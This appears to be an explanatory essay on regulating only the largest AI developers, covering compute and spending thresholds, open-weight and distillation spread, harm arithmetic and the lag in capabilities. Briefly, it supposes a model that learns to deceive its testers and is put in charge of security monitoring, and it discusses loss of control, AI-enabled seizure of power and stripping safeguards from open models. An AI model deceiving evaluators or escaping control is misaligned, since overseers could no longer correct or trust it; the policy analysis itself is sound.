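# When regulating only the largest AI developers still meaningfully reduces risk

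## What it means to regulate only the largest AI developers

Size-based regulation of artificial intelligence places safety duties on a developer only when its models, revenue or research budget pass a set figure, called the threshold. A developer above the threshold is "covered", and one that is too small, exempt or out of legal reach is "uncovered". The duties range from publishing a safety plan to testing a model before release, and most laws on advanced AI impose them on only a handful of companies.

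Supporters of regulating only the largest AI developers argue that the most serious dangers come from those few companies. Critics respond that smaller developers soon match what the largest can do, and that anyone can download a capable model and run it privately. Both positions depend on how developers build AI models and how those models spread.

### How developers train and release a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs text, images and other data through the network while an algorithm corrects the weights after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,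 the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶, a figure that appears in legislation. Thirty thousand of these chips running continuously would take five and a half weeks. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, but this does not count towards the training total. Developers have recently made large gains by using more inference compute to let models work longer on each question.

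The developer then decides how to give others access to the model. A closed model stays on machines the developer controls, and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for abuse, block a user, repair a flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to withdraw two of them in June 2026. As Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

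The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut off access to it, because anyone can download the published weights, run them on private hardware and modify them. Bengio and colleagues note that this access lets researchers study the model, poorer institutions adapt it to neglected languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also lets users retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

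Smaller developers can also learn from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's ability at lower cost. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, so it cannot by itself advance the state of the art, but it can spread the leading developers' existing capabilities faster.

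How much a rule limited to the largest developers reduces risk depends on the threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by what means and with what resources. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks companies to state the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires and to distinguish attackers by ability, from novices to advanced hacking groups. A lone extremist with some laboratory training who wants help making a pathogen could get it from any sufficiently capable model, whoever built it. In a very different case, a model still under development could learn to deceive the staff who test it, and its developer could then put it in charge of monitoring the company's own security. Only a company that has such a model can have that accident, so a rule that binds the largest developers looks far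 more promising against the accident than against the extremist.

### Where a rule can draw the line

Training compute is the most familiar trigger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that regulators can measure and verify compute, and that developers can estimate it before training starts and so know early whether the rule will apply. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject for two Washington research centres, add that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs. The weakness is that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

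A rule can instead be based on the developer's finances. California's frontier AI law applies its strictest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Research spending is a similar measure, and using it covers companies that spend heavily before they earn anything.

The remaining option is to measure what the model can do. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), describes a voluntary American scheme for testing models before release. The scheme applies to closed American models whose benchmark scores show state-of-the-art hacking ability. A capability trigger targets dangerous abilities directly, which is why Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to commission one. But no one knows whether the rule applies until someone has tested the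 model, and Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. A binding version would also give developers a reason to avoid searching thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

Legislators can combine triggers, and the choice between "and" and "or" changes which models a law covers. Adding a capability test with "or" brings in efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, while adding a minimum cost with "and" excludes cheap models. LawAI traces both changes through successive drafts of a single California bill.

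The choice of trigger depends on what "frontier" means, and Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings. It can mean the models currently at the cutting edge, a set that keeps changing, or every model above some fixed level of danger, a set that only grows. A law written for the first set will eventually stop covering models that still belong to the second.

### The case for covering firms

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover large developers as organisations and focus less on particular models or uses. Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper.

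Supporters of regulating only the largest developers think rules on how AI is used cover too much and still miss the main problem. Under one Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. If a model has a tendency to deceive, that tendency develops during training, and the model's users are unlikely to detect it.

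Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules on models because much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such failures. Risks can also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that acts very capably on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. Neither model is especially alarming unless the two are connected.

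They compare AI developers with banks rather than drugmakers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it ships because of something its manufacturer does, so the law can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and American law accordingly regulates many financial firms as institutions. An AI developer looks more like the bank because it continually changes its models and has to fend off new attacks on them. Regulating the firm also means the law doesn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, as it would if duties attached to each new model. The firm can instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found.

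This is a persuasive argument for regulating firms, but it less clearly supports regulating only large ones, since small developers can also suffer theft or sabotage. Size matters because the largest developers hold the secrets most worth stealing and run the systems that the most people depend on.

The argument for a spending trigger begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to longer reasoning at inference, when the model is used. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that American legislators favoured. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a compute rule would have to settle whether to count failed runs and the compute that generates artificial training data, and whether the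 law covers a cheaper model whose design was discovered by a covered one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference.

Compute thresholds can also become too broad, covering many models when they were meant for a few exceptional ones. The research group Epoch AI, whose projection Maldonado cites, expects roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

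Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would instead cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this rule to need revision less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models and legislators can follow those changes more easily. They offer little data for this forecast. The bookkeeping seems manageable, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), in discussing a related statistic, points out that companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes.

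Developers can still understate their spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that loose rules would let them leave out substantial work, such as discarded versions of a model. One of the paper's own principles excludes the cost behind existing open resources, so a developer that starts from someone else's published model begins its count near zero. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking past such structures, and that the split would be easy to notice among the few companies at the frontier, which they put at five to ten in the United States.

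Smaller developers are exempt by design. Startups avoid compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily, which also reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. Regulators have few people who understand frontier AI, and a short list of covered developers lets those people focus on the companies that matter most under the rules. Defenders of compute thresholds make the same argument for their own way of deciding who is covered. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation.

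A spending trigger is attractive mainly because it keeps covering the biggest spenders as they advance, but it can therefore miss developers who reach the same capability later for less money. If the ability to help an extremist make a pathogen costs $1 billion to develop this year and $100 million a few years later, the later developers will never meet the threshold.

### The objection that capabilities spread

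Critics of frontier regulation can base much of their case on points its advocates concede. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that algorithms were improving so fast that any expensive capability would cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. Distillation also helps later developers catch up faster. Once one of them publishes its model's weights, others can remove the safeguards, which according to Ball often takes very little compute. No company can then see what users ask the model to do or cut off their access.

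The largest AI developers will not all be subject to the same legislature. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Chinese laboratories have become the global default for open-weight AI. The American testing scheme also leaves out open-weight models from American companies. A law could therefore make every covered developer behave well without affecting an extremist who downloads an uncovered model. Strict rules could even increase the risk by driving people whom a covered developer would have monitored to a model that nobody monitors. If a harm requires only one successful attacker, good behaviour by most of the industry may do little to prevent it.

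Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that covering large developers may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and they admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to govern everything behind the frontier. They doubt that restrictions on possessing models would work without intensive international coordination, and they worry about what such restrictions would do to personal liberty. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, including with frontier models. They still think frontier rules are necessary, because new dangers will keep appearing first at the companies with the most powerful systems. Ball adds that watching the frontier shows a government what many more people, some of them malicious, will soon be able to do, but this preview is useful only if someone uses it to prepare.

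In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the greatest threat is AI systems that help build ever stronger successors until nobody can contain them, and that the objection therefore focuses on the wrong danger. According to the essay, developers behind the frontier lack the compute for this, even with open-weight models. On this threat model, a rule that binds a few companies covers nearly every developer that could create the danger. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

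The dispute thus looks different for each kind of harm, and for any one of them the evidence has to answer three questions.

1. Who can cause it? A harm that requires a billion-dollar training programme has few possible authors, all of them easy to find. A harm that requires a capable model and a grudge has a great many.
2. For how long can only they cause it? The lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it limits how long a rule on large developers can hold a danger back, and how long everyone else has to prepare.
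3. Does the harm move elsewhere when a rule restrains them? If an attacker whom a covered developer turns away gives up, the rule has prevented something. If the attacker gets the same help from an uncovered developer's model, the result is displacement, and the victim is no better off.

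## How much harm a partial rule can prevent

We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much harm a partial rule can prevent from the answers to these three questions. The right calculation depends on the type of harm, because some harms build up from many small contributions and others need only a single failure. The worked examples use made-up figures to show how the calculations work, not to estimate any real risk.

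### Harms that add up

Fraud is an additive harm, meaning that its total is the sum of many separate contributions. Stopping one scam reduces the total by one scam. Three quantities determine how much of an additive harm a partial rule prevents:

- s is the share of the harm that passes through covered developers.
- e is the fraction of that share that the rule stops.
- d is the fraction of the stopped harm that reappears through uncovered developers.

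The share of the total that the rule prevents is then

s × e × (1 − d)

Suppose 90% of a harm passes through covered developers, the rule stops half of that, and a tenth of what it stops reappears elsewhere. The rule then prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 40% of the total harm. If only 20% of the harm passes through covered developers and half of what the rule stops reappears, the same rule prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

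Because the factors multiply, strictness can't make up for low coverage. In the second example, a rule that stopped all harm at covered developers would still prevent only 10% of total harm, or 20% if none of it moved elsewhere. Legislators can raise e by imposing tougher duties and s by lowering the threshold. They have much less influence over d, which depends on the alternatives available to people whom covered developers turn away.

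Because s is a share of harm, market shares can be a poor estimate of it, even though they are easier to find. A developer with 2% of the world's users could account for far more than 2% of the fraud if its model never refuses a request.

A covered developer's model can also cause harm through products that other companies build on it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its system. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialists or both. In one numerical example with three specialists, a minimum for the developer alone made all three products slightly safer. A minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three less safe, because the developer could cut its own safety work knowing that the specialists would have to make up the shortfall.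 Setting a minimum for both worked best. The model reduces safety to a single number, so the result is only suggestive, but it favours starting with the general-purpose developer if a rule can bind only one of the two groups.

The share s will probably fall as capabilities spread. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that compute-based rules rely on training taking place in enormous, visible data centres, and that developers may start to spread it over many scattered machines. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. A law that at first prevents 40% of a harm could eventually prevent only 5%, even if its text stays the same.

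### Harms that need only one failure

A weakest-link harm is one that a single failure or a single successful attacker can bring about. A release of an engineered pathogen might be enough to start a pandemic, in which case stopping nine would-be attackers out of ten does not prevent nine-tenths of the deaths. The more useful quantity is the chance that at least one actor causes the harm in a given year. If the actors are independent, this is one minus the product of every actor's chance of causing none:

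1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first actor's chance of causing the harm that year, p₂ the second's, and so on.

Suppose there are five covered developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and 50 uncovered ones with a 0.1% chance each. The chance that no covered developer causes one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, and the chance that no uncovered developer does is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%. The product is 86.0%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 14.0%. A rule that halves the risk at each covered developer lowers that to 9.5%, a reduction of about a third, while binding five of the 55 developers.

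If each uncovered developer instead has a 1% chance, the total starts at about 45%, and halving the covered developers' risk reduces it only to about 42%. Even if the rule made the covered developers perfectly safe, the total would still be 39%.

Sotos (2017) uses the same calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation can last when many people are able to end it. If E actors each have a yearly chance P of doing so, the median wait for the catastrophe is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years. To estimate how many people could exploit a new genetic technique, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five papers on such techniques in eight years and found about 180,000. If each had one chance in ten million per year, the median wait would be 39 years. Publishing papers is a crude proxy for being able to build and deliver a weapon,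 and the probability is a guess. Even so, under the formula, having ten times as many capable actors raises the risk about as much as making each actor ten times as likely to act. A rule on five developers may therefore achieve little if the number of uncovered actors is growing quickly.

These actors need not be malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning agents can each take a risky step alone, and each relies on its own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best for everyone. Publishing a model's weights is such a step. If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to publish, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will publish it.

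### Where independence fails

The weakest-link calculation treats every actor's chance as separate from everyone else's, which is often wrong.

Treating developers' risks as independent can overstate the chance that at least one of them fails. Developers can share a flaw, for instance because they all rely on the same faulty safety test, and shared flaws make failures cluster. If five covered developers each have a 2% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% when the risks are independent, but only 2% when the developers can only fail together.

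Attackers also choose their targets. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) studies this kind of risk using the example of airlines that transfer baggage to one another. Terrorists look for the airline with the weakest security, so when one airline improves its checks, the others become more likely targets. According to the paper, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta, presumably because security there looked weak, and reached the Pan Am aircraft as transferred baggage.

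Displacement can also reduce a partial rule's benefit when a harm needs only one success. In the example that began at 14.0%, suppose that halving the covered developers' risk sends some attackers to uncovered developers, raising each one's risk from 0.1% to 0.15%. The total risk then falls to 11.8% instead of 9.5%, so about half the benefit disappears.

The calculation may understate a rule's benefit, because covered developers' conduct can also change the risk at uncovered ones. If thieves steal a leading model and post it online, dozens of uncovered actors quickly become more dangerous. In the example that began at 45%, if better security at covered developers also halves the risk at each uncovered one, from 1% to 0.5%, the total falls to 26% instead of 42%, and most of the reduction comes from developers the rule doesn't cover.

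A law that binds only one developer can also give another a reason to act. Suppose that a disaster at either of two developers would lead to an industry-wide ban, costing each of them $100 million. Each has a 20% chance of causing the disaster and could eliminate that chance by spending $18 million. If its rival is already safe, a developer that spends the money avoids $20 million in expected losses. If the rival is careless, the ban may come anyway, and the expected saving falls to $16 million, which is less than the developer would spend. Both may therefore stay careless, although each would spend the money if the other did. If a law forces one of them to do so, the other will save more on average than it spends by following.

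Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. Their 2007 paper, *Modeling interdependent risks*, adds that the smallest group able to tip everyone else is also the cheapest. Tipping strengthens the case for a partial rule, but it works only on uncovered actors who would suffer from the disaster and can afford to prevent it. It would not work on a fraudster with a downloaded model, who has nothing to gain from taking precautions.

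### Protection that depends on the best or worst effort

Economists classify protection against harm in a related way. A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three ways individual contributions can produce one. The amount of the good everyone gets depends on the total of the contributions under summation, on the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and on the largest under the best-shot rule.

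In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city under attack to illustrate three kinds of defence. The city's safety might depend on the total strength of a wall that everyone helps to build, or on the wall's height at its lowest point. Or the city might have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

Varian also works out whom the law should hold responsible. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, it is efficient for the party that can improve safety at the lowest cost to do all the work, and a suitable fine on that party alone achieves this. When safety depends on the lowest effort, the weakest-link case, everyone must make the same effort, so the law needs a standard of care that applies to all of them. Adding people to a weakest-link system also makes it less reliable if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for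 whom taking care is very expensive. A rule limited to the largest developers therefore suits the summation case fairly well, provided that they can improve safety at the lowest cost, but suits the weakest-link case badly.

A partial rule is best suited to best-shot protection. Someone has to find a vaccine, a fix for a software flaw or a dependable method of controlling an AI system only once, and the richest developers are plausibly the most likely to do it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of advances in formal verification, mathematically proving that a program behaves as intended. But Hirshleifer predicts that people will undersupply best-shot goods most severely, since everyone can wait for somebody else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in laboratory experiments.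 So requiring a few developers to do defensive research might be worthwhile even if no one else has to.

Hirshleifer's distinction describes contributions to a good, and it applies only partly to harms. Under a strict weakest-link rule, only the worst performer matters. But when each actor has some chance of failing, they all add to the danger. In the example with 50 uncovered developers at 1% each, the strict rule would put the total risk at 2%, the level of the worst developers, and halving the covered developers' risk would cut the total to 1%. The total actually falls from 45% to 42%. The strict rule becomes a better guide if attackers can reliably find the weakest point.

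Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than other kinds, because anyone who slacks off lowers everyone's protection, including their own. This helped to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters. But the argument assumes that everyone wants the protection to work, and an extremist wants it to fail. The result may hold among developers who all fear an accident, but it offers little reassurance about deliberate attacks.

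### Buying time

A rule that cannot stop a dangerous capability from spreading may still delay the spread until people can defend themselves. Suppose defenders need D months to prepare once a covered developer's model first has the capability, and an open-weight model matches it after L months. If the covered developer sells access to everyone immediately, the public is exposed for D months. If a rule makes the developer restrict access, attackers must wait for the open-weight model, and the exposed period shrinks to D − L months, or to zero if L exceeds D.

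With L = 5, the rule shortens the exposed period from twelve months to seven if D = 12, which leaves most of the danger in place. If D = 4, the same rule shortens it from four months to zero and removes the danger. If each exposed month carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the rule would reduce the overall chance from 11.4% to 6.8% in the first case. Until the exposed period reaches zero, preparing a month faster reduces the risk as much as delaying the spread by a month.

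The calculation assumes that defenders start work on the first day. To do that, they need to know about the capability and perhaps to use the model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the time before a dangerous capability spreads a "critical period" and says governments should require leading developers to share what they learn during it. If a developer keeps the model from everyone, defenders may not start until the open-weight version arrives. The exposed period is then D months again but starts L months later. A rule that withholds dangerous models from attackers therefore needs a way to give defenders access.

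Some dangers also last longer than any lag. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes vulnerabilities that open when a destructive technology appears and close when protection becomes affordable, and notes that some may never close. In that case D is infinite and the rule can only postpone the danger. Pilz and colleagues worry particularly about biotechnology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one helped create.

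For other capabilities, a rule on the leaders can be useful repeatedly, because each new danger that appears at the frontier starts another critical period. The rule can remain useful even as costs fall. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues point out that such savings help smaller developers catch up but also let the biggest spenders get more for their money.

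Some tasks have a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later progress hardly mattered. Once open-weight models reach the ceiling for a harmful task, leading developers' newer models give an attacker no further advantage at that task, so restricting them no longer delays the harm.

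### When slowing the leaders backfires

Safety work takes time and money, and a rule that requires it only of the leading developers could erase their lead. If covered developers are twelve months ahead and the rule slows their research by a quarter, they make nine months' worth of progress each year while uncovered developers make twelve. The lead shrinks by three months a year and disappears after four years. After that, new dangerous capabilities appear first at developers the rule does not cover, and governments lose their control over the frontier and their early warning. Pilz and colleagues accept that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety before capability.

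A rule's effect on a developer's lead depends on whether it slows research or only release. A three-month safety test before release delays public access, but the developer's internal lead doesn't shrink if research continues during the test. A requirement that slows research reduces that lead every year.

The example also assumes that followers keep up their pace when the leaders slow down. Followers that rely on distillation probably can't, because they have less to copy. A rival that does its own research can carry on, so the rule seems most likely to backfire when a well-funded developer is outside the legislature's jurisdiction.

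*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model by Armstrong and colleagues of a race to develop AI. Each competitor chooses a level of safety, and more safety means slower development. The danger comes at the end of the race, if the winner built its system unsafely. The effect of a rule on the leader therefore depends on how far adequate safety sets it back compared with its lead in ability. If the leader is ten points ahead and adequate safety sets it back three, the rule works very well, since the leader still wins and its system is safe. If adequate safety sets it back twelve points, the same rule lets a rival win, and that rival may have taken no care at all. A partial rule is less likely to backfire when the leader is further ahead or when safety methods slow development less.

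A partial rule can backfire even if no one loses a race. In the formula for additive harms, d can exceed one if people do more damage after they move. For example, a covered developer would have caught a fraudster after ten scams, but the fraudster might commit twelve with a downloaded model before anyone intervenes. With s = 0.2, e = 0.5 and d = 1.2, the rule increases total harm by 2%.

### A provisional sorting of the threats

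Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by the harms involved and the motives behind them. In a "type-1" vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that a few of the many people capable of it will choose it. In "type-2a", a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do so. In "type-2b", many actors each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. Bostrom was writing about the devastation of civilisation, but the same structures appear in smaller harms.

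The table sorts the main threat models by structure. The judgements in its last column are based on reasoning about who could cause each harm, and measurements could show them to be wrong.

| Threat model | How the harm comes about | Who could cause it | Likely value of a rule on the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | One failure may be enough | The few developers with the most capable systems | High while they keep their lead |
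| Seizure of power | The strongest actor overpowers the rest | Leading developers and governments | High for companies, low for states |
| Theft of weights | One theft is enough, and thieves choose the target | Spies or criminals targeting valuable models | High if it covers every attractive target |
| Biological attack | One success may be enough | Anyone with a capable model and the means to make and release a pathogen | Mostly a delay |
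| Cyberattack | Losses usually add up, but one attack can be catastrophic | Criminals and states | A delay, which quick repairs could make decisive |
| Fraud | Losses add up | Anyone with an adequate model | Low once open-weight models are good enough |
| Abusive images | Harms to individual victims add up | Anyone with an adequate image model | Low once open-weight models are good enough |

Loss of control resembles the weakest-link example in which five covered developers account for most of the risk. The rule may only delay the danger, however. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if the leaders recognise a model is uncontrollable and decline to deploy it, falling costs will eventually let someone else build one. The delay is most valuable if researchers use it to find a control method that later developers can adopt.

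In a seizure of power, a company's leadership or a faction within a government would use AI to take control of a country. They would need an advantage over everyone who might resist, so a developer a year behind the frontier is unlikely to succeed. The spread of capable models might even reduce the danger by strengthening those who resist. Companies the rule doesn't cover are less of a concern here than governments, which may exempt themselves from their own rules and cannot easily impose rules on one another.

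Theft of model weights is a weakest-link harm among developers that hold valuable models. If a rule secures the five largest developers and the sixth has a model nearly as good, thieves can target the sixth instead. Security duties may therefore need a lower threshold than other duties.

A biological attack fits Bostrom's type-1 vulnerability, which includes destruction that is somewhat difficult to cause if a single success does enough damage. If a five-person team with moderate skills could make a biological agent capable of killing billions after a year's work, he thinks some group would probably do it within a few years. Specialised biological models may also escape a compute threshold from the start. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, at only 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They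 suggest further barriers that would work whichever model an attacker used, such as controls on laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Thefts and ransom payments add up across thousands of victims, whereas one successful attack on a power grid could be a disaster. Defence is partly best-shot, because one researcher with a strong model can find a flaw and write a patch that works for everybody. But the patch protects only those who install it, so D is the time until enough people have installed it, which could be much longer than the time needed to write it.

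The performance ceiling for fraud and abusive images is probably low, because a convincing scam message or fake sexual image does not need the most capable model. Once a downloadable model is good enough, s falls, d rises and the result approaches the 5% example. But these harms are additive, so preventing 5% of them would still spare some victims entirely.

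## How fast capabilities spread beyond the largest developers

Most of the judgements in the table above depend on the lag (L in the earlier calculation). Researchers have measured it repeatedly since late 2025, with estimates ranging from about two to ten months. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different methods and partly because some capabilities spread faster than others.

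### Why large developers get there first

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Money buys arithmetic, at a price that falls as chips improve, and arithmetic buys performance, at a rate that rises as algorithms improve. They write this as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where p is performance, i is the money a developer invests in compute, f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance.

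Progress in either conversion has what the paper calls an "access effect", which helps followers because a given level of performance costs less, and a "performance effect", which helps leaders because a given budget buys more. The leader has usually advanced further by the time smaller developers reach its old level, so new capabilities, dangerous or not, tend to appear first at the biggest spenders.

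According to the paper, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost roughly $28 million in a year and $8 million in two. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 22 months to reach the leader's present level, or 12 months if costs fall tenfold a year, as Ball estimated.

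Pilz and colleagues expect the real gap to be wider than the simple model implies, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than anyone else and keep some of their discoveries secret. They conclude that overseeing these companies helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

Yet some developers have caught up in much less than 22 months. About four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched it on several tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively puts o1's at ten times that. Something besides a fall in the compute needed for training must have helped DeepSeek.

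Capabilities spread even faster when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a group that just wants to use the model then pays only to run it.

### How much followers owe to distillation

According to Epoch AI, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has three ways to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs.

Poorer developers have no special advantage in inventing new methods, since testing ideas takes compute and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. They can copy the leaders, but this takes time. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on. Even a developer that learned a rival's whole recipe on release day would have to train its own model, which might take three months. Leaders can also adopt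 followers' ideas, especially when the followers publish their work.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, mostly helps developers who are behind. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

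The three companies took very different amounts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes that DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, which he considers too few to have much effect on its next model. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. Lambert estimates that those two might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with about 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. The data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could noticeably improve a model, though Lambert doubts that anyone could express the benefit as a number of months.

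Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute distillation saves relies on patchy evidence. When DeepSeek trained small models on R1's outputs, the apparent saving was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so a single benchmark can be very misleading. Across a wider range of tests, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers also used other techniques, so this is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower several times more efficient but probably doesn't close a tenfold gap.

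This fits the earlier arithmetic reasonably well. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold gap shrinks to a factor of 2.5. Falling costs would close that gap in about nine months instead of 22, and nine months is near the upper end of the lags that researchers have measured. But four is only one reading of "several", so the match could be a coincidence.

Distillation may also matter less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that outputs from a leading developer's model are most useful in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate worked answers. Developers then put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which it has to learn mainly from its own attempts. Imitation's share of the final performance shrinks as this later stage contributes more. The strongest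 model also often isn't the best teacher. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced two of the leading open-weight models of summer 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The US government has given distillation more weight. An April 2026 White House memorandum said that distilled models look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking tests give the accusation some support. But *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* offers a counterexample. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus on a test of finding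 and exploiting real software flaws. The test was private, so Z.ai could not have prepared for the questions.

A rule requiring covered developers to guard against distillation would probably lengthen the lag somewhat, but it is unlikely to stop the spread and would affect followers unevenly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback that mainly hurts independent companies, because China's large technology groups have plenty of their own data.

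### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually take an open-weight model and look for the closed model it has caught up with. The results depend on which tests they use and what they count as catching up.

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Its earlier estimate, published in October 2025, covered the period since January 2023.

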